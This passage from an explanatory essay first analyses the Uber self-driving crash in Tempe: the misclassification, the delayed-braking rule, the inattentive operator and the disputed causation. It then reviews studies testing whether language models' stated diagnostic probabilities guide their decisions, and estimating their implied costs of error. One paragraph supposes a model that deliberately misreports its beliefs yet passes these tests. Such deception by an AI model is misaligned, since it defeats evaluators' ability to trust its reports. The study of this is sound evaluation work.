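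The wrong belief began to affect the car's plan 1.5 seconds before impact. The software classified the pedestrian as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

### Faults in the braking rule

From then on the software correctly predicted a collision, but the decision rule kept it from braking hard. ATG defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the jerk threshold limited how quickly braking force could build. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay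 began.

After the delay, the software would brake as hard as the limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

ATG told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. That reason depends both on how often ATG believed the software detected hazards that weren't there and on how harmful it judged a needless emergency stop to be. As with the medical chatbot, we cannot tell from the decision to wait how much each contributed. ATG later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

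The risk of false alarms is a weaker justification for not braking hard after the delay, because the software had already had a second to check. The rule in effect gave no value to making an unavoidable collision less severe. This could be a fault in the values assigned to outcomes, if somebody at ATG had made that judgement, or in the decision rule, if nobody had considered it.

### The operator and the company

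The braking rule relied on the operator to intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

ATG had reason to doubt that an operator would always be watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In autumn 2017 it also cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse when failures are rare. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times with the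 software driving.

The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as ATG's, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. ATG had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to assess the combined effect of these decisions. ATG trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company knew about this behaviour even though its software did not account for it.

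### Which single change would have been enough

Leaving Volvo's emergency braking on is the best-supported single change. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gives as the pedestrian system's upper limit. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

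An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding in time.

ATG ran a September 2018 version of its software on the crash data and reported that it would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. This version kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, notes that it also contained "other changes". The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, which the old software never did. The simulation therefore can't show which repair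 would have prevented the crash. Allowing for pedestrians crossing anywhere might not have helped by itself, because the old software would still have classified her as something else.

We can use the logged speeds to estimate the effect of changing the braking rule. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that this car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment could therefore have stopped the car just in time if the brakes had responded instantly. If they had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph.

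Removing only the one-second delay would have done much less. The software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits on deceleration and jerk, so it would only have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier. If ATG had also allowed it to brake up to those limits to soften a collision, the car would have hit her at between 31 and 35 mph. ATG later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and also including that change lowers the estimated impact speed to about 22 mph. These figures ignore the extra time a slower car would have given her to walk clear.

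Even under the old rule, the car could have stopped in time if the software had formed a correct belief early enough. By the same arithmetic, the car could have stopped within both limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software would not have treated this as an emergency, so it would not have started the delay. But at 2.5 seconds before impact, it was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

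### Why "the cause" is not unique

The software mispredicted the pedestrian's path until it was too late for ordinary braking, the rule prevented full emergency braking, Volvo's system was off, and the operator was looking away. If any one of these had been different, the collision would probably have been avoided or been much less severe.

Under a common test of causation, a fault caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. When the harm required several faults together, each one passes. The test also doesn't determine each fault's share of responsibility. If four repairs would each have prevented the whole loss, crediting each with the full amount gives 400% of the loss, so dividing a loss among interacting faults requires a further convention.

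The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He thinks the NTSB was right to stress that vigilance inevitably fades after so many uneventful trips, and finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the cause and Uber as only a contributor.

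Both sides accept the same sequence of events but disagree about which necessary condition to call the cause, so the logs cannot resolve this dispute. An engineer choosing a repair can avoid that question and ask whether each change would have prevented this crash and which others it could prevent. Better path prediction would also help when no operator is present, and functional emergency braking would also help when the software makes a different mistake about a path.

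### What separate modules made visible

Investigators could assign faults to steps because the software had separate steps and recorded the result of each. They could interpret the labels and predicted paths and check them against the pedestrian's real movements, but they also needed to know the rules that connected the labels to the paths. The log shows that the software predicted no movement after a change of label, but investigators needed ATG's description of the design to explain that the software had ignored the earlier positions. The company supplied both the data and the explanation, and its chief of staff was a member of the NTSB's vehicle automation group.

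A single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking need not produce any label or predicted path. If it drove into a pedestrian, investigators would have its inputs and its commands, which is close to the outside view of the Tempe crash. They could rerun it with altered inputs or try to read intermediate states from its internal activations, but they would have no ready-made list of its conclusions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company once used a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla gave it up because human values proved hard to write down as code.

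Hand-designed modules also lose information at the boundaries between them, as ATG's did when a new label erased an object's history. Training the whole system together lets it learn what to pass on, and the system can still have separate components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end, with error signals passing back through every component, but still outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Understanding AI points out that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the model's list of objects is complete.

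Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that a separate layer in its cars checks each path the model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. It also argues that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions. Waymo's head of onboard software made a similar case against competitors' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but if investigators had records from both the model and the checking layer, they could distinguish the model's error in proposing a bad path from the layer's failure to reject it.

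However, the object list would be weaker evidence than ATG's labels. Waymo's components also exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training, and the path planner can use these as well as the listed objects. A pedestrian could therefore appear correctly on the list while the plan depended on something else, much as a chatbot's stated probability can differ from the one its advice is based on.

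## Medical diagnosis: do stated probabilities guide decisions?

A language model's stated probabilities can help show whether an error came from a wrong belief or from misjudging how bad each kind of mistake would be, but only if the model acts on those probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (first posted as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do so when diagnosing patients.

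### Two questions about the same patient

The researchers described each patient to a model twice, in separate conversations. In one they asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In the other they asked whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have it, and which answer it would give if it had to choose. They converted the replies into one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They didn't tell the model how bad each mistake would be.

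They kept the conversations separate so that stating a probability couldn't influence the diagnosis, as it can in experiments on people.

There were four tasks:

- Heart disease: the patients came from hospital records at Columbia University Medical Center. The model judged whether each had moderate or worse structural heart disease, from facts such as age and the results of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
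- Diabetes: the patients came from a US telephone survey about health and habits, in which people also reported whether a doctor had told them they had diabetes or prediabetes.
- Fever: the cases came from a Bayesian network, a model of how causes and symptoms depend on one another, which an expert in children's medicine had built.
- Colic: the cases came from a second network by the same expert, on why infants cry.

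Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated the questions five times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, all released in 2025, and ran GPT-5 at both high and minimal levels of reasoning. The researchers knew whether each patient had the condition but did not tell the models.

### When the diagnosis reveals more than the probability

Suppose that a model gives 100 patients the same probability of disease, 40%, and that 40 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 50 patients and rules it out in the other 50. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about who has the disease, about 20 patients in each group should have it. If instead 30 of the diagnosed patients and only 10 of the others have it, the diagnoses draw on information that the stated probability leaves out.

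The condition that this model violates is conditional independence. Write A for the action, θ for the patient's true state (1 with the condition, 0 without it) and p for the stated probability. For every action a,

Pr(A = a | p, θ) = Pr(A = a | p).

Among cases where the model states the same probability, its action should be statistically independent of the patient's true state. A stated probability that meets this condition is a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything about the patient's state that the model uses in deciding. We can call this check a sufficiency test.

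A miscalibrated model can pass. If 70 of the 100 patients given a 40% probability had the disease, the stated probability would be far too low, but the model would still pass if each group contained 35 of those 70. A model with the wrong costs can also pass, because its costs affect how often it diagnoses the disease in patients with a given probability, but not which of those patients it diagnoses.

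### Choices that rise with the probability

A model that stated random probabilities and diagnosed patients by coin toss would also pass the sufficiency test, because its choices would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model's choices shift consistently as its stated probability rises.

A hypothetical model must either diagnose a disease or rule it out. It diagnoses the disease in 20% of the patients to whom it gives a low probability, 60% of those with a medium probability and 40% of those with a high one. No weighting of false diagnoses against missed ones explains why the share rises and then falls, because a higher probability should either consistently favour a diagnosis or consistently count against one.

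With a third action, one share may sensibly rise and then fall:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Middling | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The test therefore looks at all the actions together. Let q(a, p) be the share of patients with stated probability p for whom the model takes action a. Let d(a) be how much more valuable that action is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. Then for any two stated probabilities p < p′, summing over the actions,

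Σ q(a, p) × d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) × d(a).

If we set d to 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the sums for the table are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, so this model passes. For two possible states, the inequality is equivalent to a more general condition called cyclic monotonicity.

Testers don't need to know the values d(a). Yamin and colleagues divided the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and had a program search for values of d(a) between 0 and 1 that made the sum rise from each group to the next. Their statistic is the smallest of these rises under the best values the program found. It is 0.45 for the table above. For the model that diagnosed 20%, 60% and 40% of patients, the sum still falls by 0.2 under the best values, so the statistic is −0.2.

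### What passing both tests establishes

Both tests follow from a theory of choice called perturbed utility maximisation, which describes agents that pursue goals imperfectly. The agent chooses λ(a), the probability of taking each action a, so as to maximise

Σ λ(a) × expected utility of a − C(λ).

C is a penalty on the mix of actions, and it must be strictly convex so that there is a single best mix. An agent that would otherwise always take the best action may, with this penalty, also take others, usually more often when they are nearly as good. One choice of C gives the noisy rationality common in inverse reinforcement learning. Another penalises departures from a default policy, much as developers do when they fine-tune language models. The theory also covers common models of rational inattention.

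Yamin and colleagues require utility to depend only on the action and the patient's true state. If it could also depend on other details of the patient, every model would pass, because Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanation, that an agent values whatever it does, would always apply.

They prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient. Any perturbed utility maximiser whose beliefs are the stated probabilities satisfies both. If a model satisfies both, some such agent would produce exactly the same data, although its penalty may be convex without being strictly convex. To prove this second part, they construct an agent that takes the stated probability and chooses each action as often as the model did at that probability. Conditional independence ensures that this agent's actions have the same relation to the true outcomes as the model's, and monotonicity ensures that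 its choices are optimal for some utilities and some penalty.

The proof holds whatever the model's costs are, so unusual costs can't explain a failure. This improves on tests that use decisions alone, where an error in the costs could look exactly like an error in the prior odds.

Passing both tests does not prove that a model holds the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to refute the report, and note that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. Suppose a model treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and so makes a diagnosis at 50%, but always reports a fifth of the odds it believes. It then reports a belief of 50% as 17% and a belief of 90% as 64%. These reports keep the patients in the right order and never give two different beliefs the same number, so the model passes. Someone who trusted the reports would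 see it diagnose patients at 17% and conclude that it treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm. An honest model that understated its probabilities in this way would produce the same data.

### Results on the four tasks

The researchers tested sufficiency by estimating conditional mutual information, which is zero if the action adds no information beyond the stated probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, with 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero. Estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on colic.

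To see how much this matters, they trained random forests (predictors that average many decision trees) to predict the true state, first from the stated probability alone and then from the stated probability and the action. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the mean squared error on new cases. In the invented example of 100 patients at 40%, adding the action reduces the error from 0.24 to 0.20, or 17%.

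| Task | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, minimal | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9* | 18.4* | 22.4* | 14.6* |
| Colic | 6.9* | 6.3 | −3.5* | 11.1* |
| Fever | 1.9* | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | about 30* |
| Average | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

Asterisks mark 95% intervals that exclude zero. The figure for Llama on diabetes follows from the published averages.

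Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair as an average, but on heart disease, adding the action reduced the prediction error by about 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Adding it clearly improved the predictions in only eight of the 16 combinations. It made them worse for DeepSeek-R1 on colic, which can happen when a predictor fits chance patterns in its training cases.

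A model that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis could have a small figure without being coherent, because its actions would reveal almost nothing. This may explain the figures near zero on diabetes, where the choices hardly changed as the stated probability rose.

The models did better on monotonicity. In nine combinations the 95% interval for the statistic was above zero, so the choices shifted strictly in the right direction. Another six intervals started at zero, which is consistent with choices that sometimes stay flat. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, and the reversal was very small (−0.011). On colic, Llama had the highest statistic (0.266) even though its actions there carried the most information beyond its stated probabilities, so a stated probability can guide a model's decisions even when other information also influences them.

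The researchers recalibrated the probabilities with isotonic regression, which never reverses their order. All 16 combinations still failed the sufficiency test, and the conditional mutual information rose in 15 of them. Recalibration can't fix this fault because it gives every patient who received 40% the same new number, so it cannot recover whatever the model used to tell those patients apart. Isotonic regression also tends to merge neighbouring values. If it maps both 35% and 40% to 50%, it discards a distinction that the model's actions may still reflect.

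### Noise or undisclosed information

Random variation in stated probabilities could cause a model to fail the sufficiency test, though Yamin and colleagues take a failure to mean that an agent must "know more than they say". When they repeated a question, the answers had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Suppose a model's beliefs about two patients are 30% and 50%, and chance puts both reports at 40%. In a separate conversation, the model will still tend to diagnose the second patient more often. Its diagnoses then add information beyond the stated probabilities even though it has withheld nothing, and averaging several reports would be a better remedy than searching for hidden knowledge. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' repeated judgements, like people's, vary most in the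 middle of the range, which is also where a diagnosis could easily go either way.

The decision question asked whether the patient was likely to have the condition, so the reply is close to a second, coarser report of the model's belief. A mismatch between the reply and the stated probability is therefore weaker evidence about how the model would act if its diagnosis had consequences.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for noise from the start. Wilder also worked on the diagnosis study. They treat a model's belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and each of its answers as a noisy reading of that number. For a yes-or-no decision,

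log odds of choosing yes = α + β × log odds of z,

where α and β may differ between questions. If β is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes at a threshold, and if it is small, the model's choices depend only weakly on its belief.

Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They asked for probabilities in some questions and decisions in others, with or without stated thresholds, costs or betting odds. They then inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

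Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement, which is some evidence against the models having separate knowledge that they use only in decisions. Given z, the actions of capable models usually added little information about the outcome. Noise in single reports may therefore explain much of what the diagnosis study found in the stronger models, though the tasks differed.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief changes considerably while it reasons. A model asked about the same patient in two separate conversations may therefore reach a different belief in each. Its stated probability and its diagnosis could then disagree even if each accurately reflects the model's belief in that conversation. Using separate conversations prevents one answer from influencing the other, but it also makes this kind of mismatch possible.

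Llama's stated probabilities also shifted in a way that random noise doesn't explain. Yamin and colleagues added a note to the probability question saying that they would score the answer by its squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. The note changed Llama's stated probabilities by 22 percentage points on average (root mean square), and those of GPT-5 with high reasoning by 7, although nothing about the patients had changed. Later work on training targets models whose beliefs shift when payoffs appear.

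### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent among themselves. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of an abnormal ECG. It puts the probability of heart disease at 80% if the ECG is abnormal and 20% if it is normal. Its overall probability of heart disease should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If it answers 55% when asked directly, its probabilities can't all be right. The rule behind this check is the law of iterated expectation. For an unknown feature z that must take one of several values,

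P(disease) = Σ P(disease | value of z) × P(value of z).

Yamin and colleagues applied the check to all four tasks. The models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of random forests trained on the correct probabilities, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this check, because an agent can act consistently on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. If the model in the example treats the patient exactly as it treats everyone else at 55%, it can pass both tests of its decisions. Zhu and Griffiths had already found similar violations of the rules of probability, with the same systematic deviations as in human judgements.

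A model's beliefs can also be inconsistent with each other when new evidence arrives. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a second probability. They also asked how probable the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The mean squared gap between the stated and calculated probabilities ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to typical gaps of 24 and 50 percentage points. For six of the seven models, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of stating how probable a whole set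 of measurements is, but that difficulty cannot explain why the predictions became worse.

### Bets against the stated probability

Pal and colleagues also compared the models' beliefs with their bets. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended, and obtained each model's probability for each event. They then gave the model $100 and a market price, told it to form its own estimate, and asked for the bet that would maximise a stated utility. Suppose the utility is the logarithm of wealth, and the model believes an event has a 35% chance when the market price implies 25%. The model should then bet (0.35 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) of its money on Yes, or about $13.30.

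No model bet on the side its stated probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, under any combination of utility and method of measuring belief. Under many of these combinations, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the wrong side in most cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of nothing would have been.

On a fair coin with a market price of 25% or 75%, six of the seven models always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet the right amount, so an inability to calculate bets is not the main explanation. Noise can't be the full explanation either. If a model's belief is close to the market price, a small random change can reverse the side it should bet on, but unrelated noise would push the rate of agreement towards 50%, not below it.

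The betting prompt may have contributed. The example that Pal and colleagues published includes a worked bet on Yes but none on No, whereas their prompt for the coin toss has one of each. A model that copied the example would bet on the wrong side whenever its stated probability was below the market's. Copying could also explain why a model's choices of side under the two utilities they tried had correlations of around 85% to 90%. Pal and colleagues interpret those correlations as evidence that the models act consistently, but not on the beliefs they state.

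Better-calibrated models did not reliably bet more in line with their beliefs. When Pal and colleagues took a model's belief from the probabilities it assigned to the answers "T" and "F", the relationship was negative (rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two utilities). When they asked the model to state its probability instead, the correlations were weakly positive (0.25 and 0.11). With only seven models, none of these figures is strong evidence of a trend.

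Other experiments also give conflicting results on how closely models' actions follow their stated beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. But in *Steering the Herd* (2025), a model received a prior and a signal, stated its updated probability, and then decided whether to buy an item that would pay 1 if the state of the world was good. It mostly bought when the price was below its stated probability and declined when the price was above. This task was much simpler, though, and the model may have matched its choice to the probability it had just stated. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design, with known correct probabilities and utilities specified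 for the model, so a mismatch between belief and action can't come from testers guessing the model's preferences wrongly.

How testers measure a model's beliefs can determine whether it looks coherent. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones, which is the monotonicity condition in a new setting. Pal and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers kept. The correlation averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro across four sets of questions.

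On a set of short factual questions, the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in an answer and its tendency to keep that answer after a challenge was −0.89, so the model seemed to abandon the answers it was surest of. Confidence here was the probability the model assigned to "T" when asked whether its answer was true. When confidence was instead measured by how many of 100 fresh answers matched the original, the correlation was 0.64. The second measure is also biased, because an answer that varies between attempts is more likely to change after a challenge whatever the model believes. But an engineer who had only the first figure could have spent a long time trying to repair the model's decisions when the fault may have been in the measure of confidence.

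## Medical diagnosis: estimating costs and predicting repairs

If a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities closely enough, we can use both to estimate how heavily it weighs the harm of each kind of mistake. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the same four diagnostic tasks and the same models. It then used the estimates to predict how much a repair would help, and checked the predictions by trying the repair.

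### Fitting costs to decisions

The researchers again asked for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. They assume that a model assigns costs to false alarms, misses and deferrals. The expected costs of diagnosing and ruling out follow the same formulas as those of referring a patient and keeping one at home. Deferring has a fixed cost.

Suppose the costs are 2 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 1 for a deferral. A model that always took the action with the lowest expected cost would diagnose the disease at probabilities above 50%, rule it out below 10% and defer in between. Three actions require two thresholds, so the researchers need two cost ratios: the miss cost and the deferral cost, each divided by the false-alarm cost. In emergency triage, where the only choice is whether to refer, Yamin and colleagues fit a single ratio in the same way.

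Real models don't switch so sharply, and the researchers allow for this with a multinomial logit, the economist's usual model of choice among several options. It adds a random amount, which the observer can't see, to the cost of each action. If those amounts follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of action a is

Pr(a) = exp(−expected cost of a / β) / Σ exp(−expected cost of each action / β),

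where β is the noise level. This is the noisy rationality of inverse reinforcement learning, with costs in place of values.

If the model gives a patient a 40% probability of having the disease and β is 1, the expected costs are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for diagnosing, 0.4 × 10 = 4 for ruling out and 1 for deferring. The exponentials of the negative costs are 0.301, 0.018 and 0.368, which add up to 0.687. Dividing each by the sum gives a 43.8% chance that the model diagnoses the disease, a 2.7% chance that it rules it out and a 53.5% chance that it defers.

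Suppose the model did diagnose this patient and also decided two other cases. We can compare the miss cost of 10 with a miss cost of 2, keeping the other costs the same, by calculating how probable the three decisions are under each.

| Stated probability | Decision | Chance if a miss costs 10 | Chance if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rule out | 40.8% | 60.6% |
| 40% | Diagnose | 43.8% | 26.9% |
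| 80% | Diagnose | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| All three | | 11.5% | 8.8% |

The bottom row shows the likelihood of each set of costs. The three decisions are only 1.3 times as likely under the higher miss cost as under the lower one, but with 60 patients in the same pattern, the ratio would be more than 200 to 1. A program searches for the set of costs with the highest likelihood over all the cases.

### Why only the ratios can be recovered

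Doubling all three costs and β leaves every fraction in the formula the same. Costs of 4, 20 and 2 with a β of 2 still give the patient at 40% a 43.8% chance of a diagnosis. We therefore can't tell from the decisions whether a model assigns high costs to mistakes but chooses erratically, or assigns lower costs and chooses more steadily.

Bierlaire makes the same point more generally in *Choice with multiple alternatives*. The data determine only the products of the scale and the coefficients, so analysts usually set the scale to 1, but he notes that the scale still exists. If a new prompt made a model's choices steadier without changing its priorities, all three fitted costs would rise, and a reader looking only at the miss cost might conclude that the model had become more cautious. The ratios between the costs would stay the same because β cancels.

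The ratios can still be hard to interpret. With the plain decision prompt, some models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks, and the fitted deferral cost was close to zero. That leaves few diagnoses for estimating how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm. The prompt also didn't mention any cost of deferring or any further test that would follow. A model that answered that it couldn't decide may only have been expressing uncertainty, but the logit counts that answer as a choice with a low deferral cost.

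### Self-reported and fitted costs

Asking a model for its costs would be much easier. The researchers asked for the relative costs of the two errors and of deferral, first for each task in general and then for particular patients. They used each set of costs and the stated probability to work out which action had the lowest expected cost, then counted how often the model had chosen it.

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, by patient |
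|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

Every model tended to report a higher ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost than its decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the costs models report don't reliably describe how they decide.

The table exaggerates the difference somewhat because the researchers scored the fitted costs on the same decisions used to fit them. Three adjustable numbers can't overfit 200 varied decisions by much, but they can easily match a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions made by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the self-reported costs matched none. If the model almost always deferred, a deferral cost near zero would be enough to produce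 the 98.6% match, and we would learn very little from it about the model's priorities.

In four of the 16 combinations of model and task, the costs that a model reported for particular patients matched its decisions more often than the fitted costs did. For Llama on heart disease, the reported costs matched 68.0% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5%. This can happen because the program maximises the likelihood rather than the number of matches.

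The wording of the question is also a problem. The model was told that it was helping to design a clinical decision support system, or to decide about one patient, and was asked what the relative costs "should be". A model could give a sensible answer about good medical practice that didn't describe its own decisions. The mismatch between the model's answer and its decisions matters to anyone who would rely on the answer, but it is weak evidence that a model can't describe its own priorities when asked directly.

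In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented agents, each with random weights on five features of the options, such as the ceiling height of a flat. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training, so common sense couldn't explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices that the researchers had not trained the model to make.

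These results are consistent with the diagnosis study, because a correlation is unaffected by exaggeration by a constant factor. A model that reported every weight at double its true size would still score a perfect 1, but a cost ratio that was double its true value would move a diagnostic threshold and change decisions.

Both studies used hypothetical choices. No patient's treatment depended on the diagnoses, so the fitted costs may not describe what a model would do when treatment was at stake. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) set a stricter standard by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose.

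### How errors in the beliefs affect the costs

The researchers need to know the beliefs behind decisions to estimate costs from those decisions, but they have only the stated probabilities. They checked in several ways whether errors in those probabilities would change the results.

First, they added random noise to the probabilities and fitted the costs again. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points changed the median cost ratios under the plain prompt by at most 2.5%. Next, they asked for each probability five times and used the average, which changed the ratios by less than 2%. The second check is more convincing because repeated answers vary by 9 to 11 points, about twice the noise added in the first. Smolin and Wilder provide further support, finding that for the best models, a single stated probability gives over 90% of the predictive performance they could get from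 all of a model's other answers.

A third check replaced the original probabilities with ones each model gave after reading a set of costs. The fitted ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost typically changed by 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models and by 0.59 for Llama.

These checks would not reveal a systematic error, such as a model always reporting a fifth of the odds it acts on. They show that the estimates are stable, which is necessary but not sufficient for the estimates to be correct.

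### Predicting what stated costs will do

A better test is whether the estimates predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a user wants a miss to count five times as much as a false alarm, but the model's decisions imply a ratio of 1. The researchers simulate an agent that has the model's stated beliefs and always takes the action with the lowest expected cost. They score its decisions against the patients' true conditions, using the user's costs. If the agent's total loss is 100 with a ratio of 1 and 60 with a ratio of 5, the predicted reduction in loss from correcting the ratio is 40%.

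Yamin and colleagues then wrote the user's costs into the prompt and measured the real model's loss. If the loss fell from 110 to 77, for example, the actual gain was 30%. They repeated this for several sets of costs with every model and task, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.56. The predictions account for about 31% of the variation in the actual gains (0.56 squared), so they are useful but far from exact.

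One reason for the shortfall is that the models didn't fully adopt the costs. To measure this, the researchers fitted new costs to the decisions the models made after the prompt and compared them with the target on a logarithmic scale. A model that starts at a ratio of 2 and reaches 4 when the target is 8 has moved halfway, because it has made one of the two doublings required. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed close to the target most often, though it moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings and was the most likely to stop short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

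When the researchers repeated the simulation with the costs that each model had actually adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91, which accounts for about 83% of the variation. This is no longer a forecast, because the adopted costs come from the decisions made after the prompt, and those decisions also determine the actual gain. The higher figure does show that changing two cost ratios, with beliefs held fixed, is enough to describe most of the prompt's effect. This description could have failed, for example if the prompt had made the models choose haphazardly.

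Some models' beliefs may have changed when they saw the costs. When the researchers asked for a probability with the costs in view, Llama's answers moved by 22 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's by 16. Repeating the question without the costs moved them by about 10 and 9. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the answers moved by 11 points with the costs in view and 9 on repetition, so its beliefs hardly responded to the costs. Since a higher probability and a higher cost for a missed diagnosis can produce the same decision, the estimate of the costs Llama adopted may partly reflect a change in belief.

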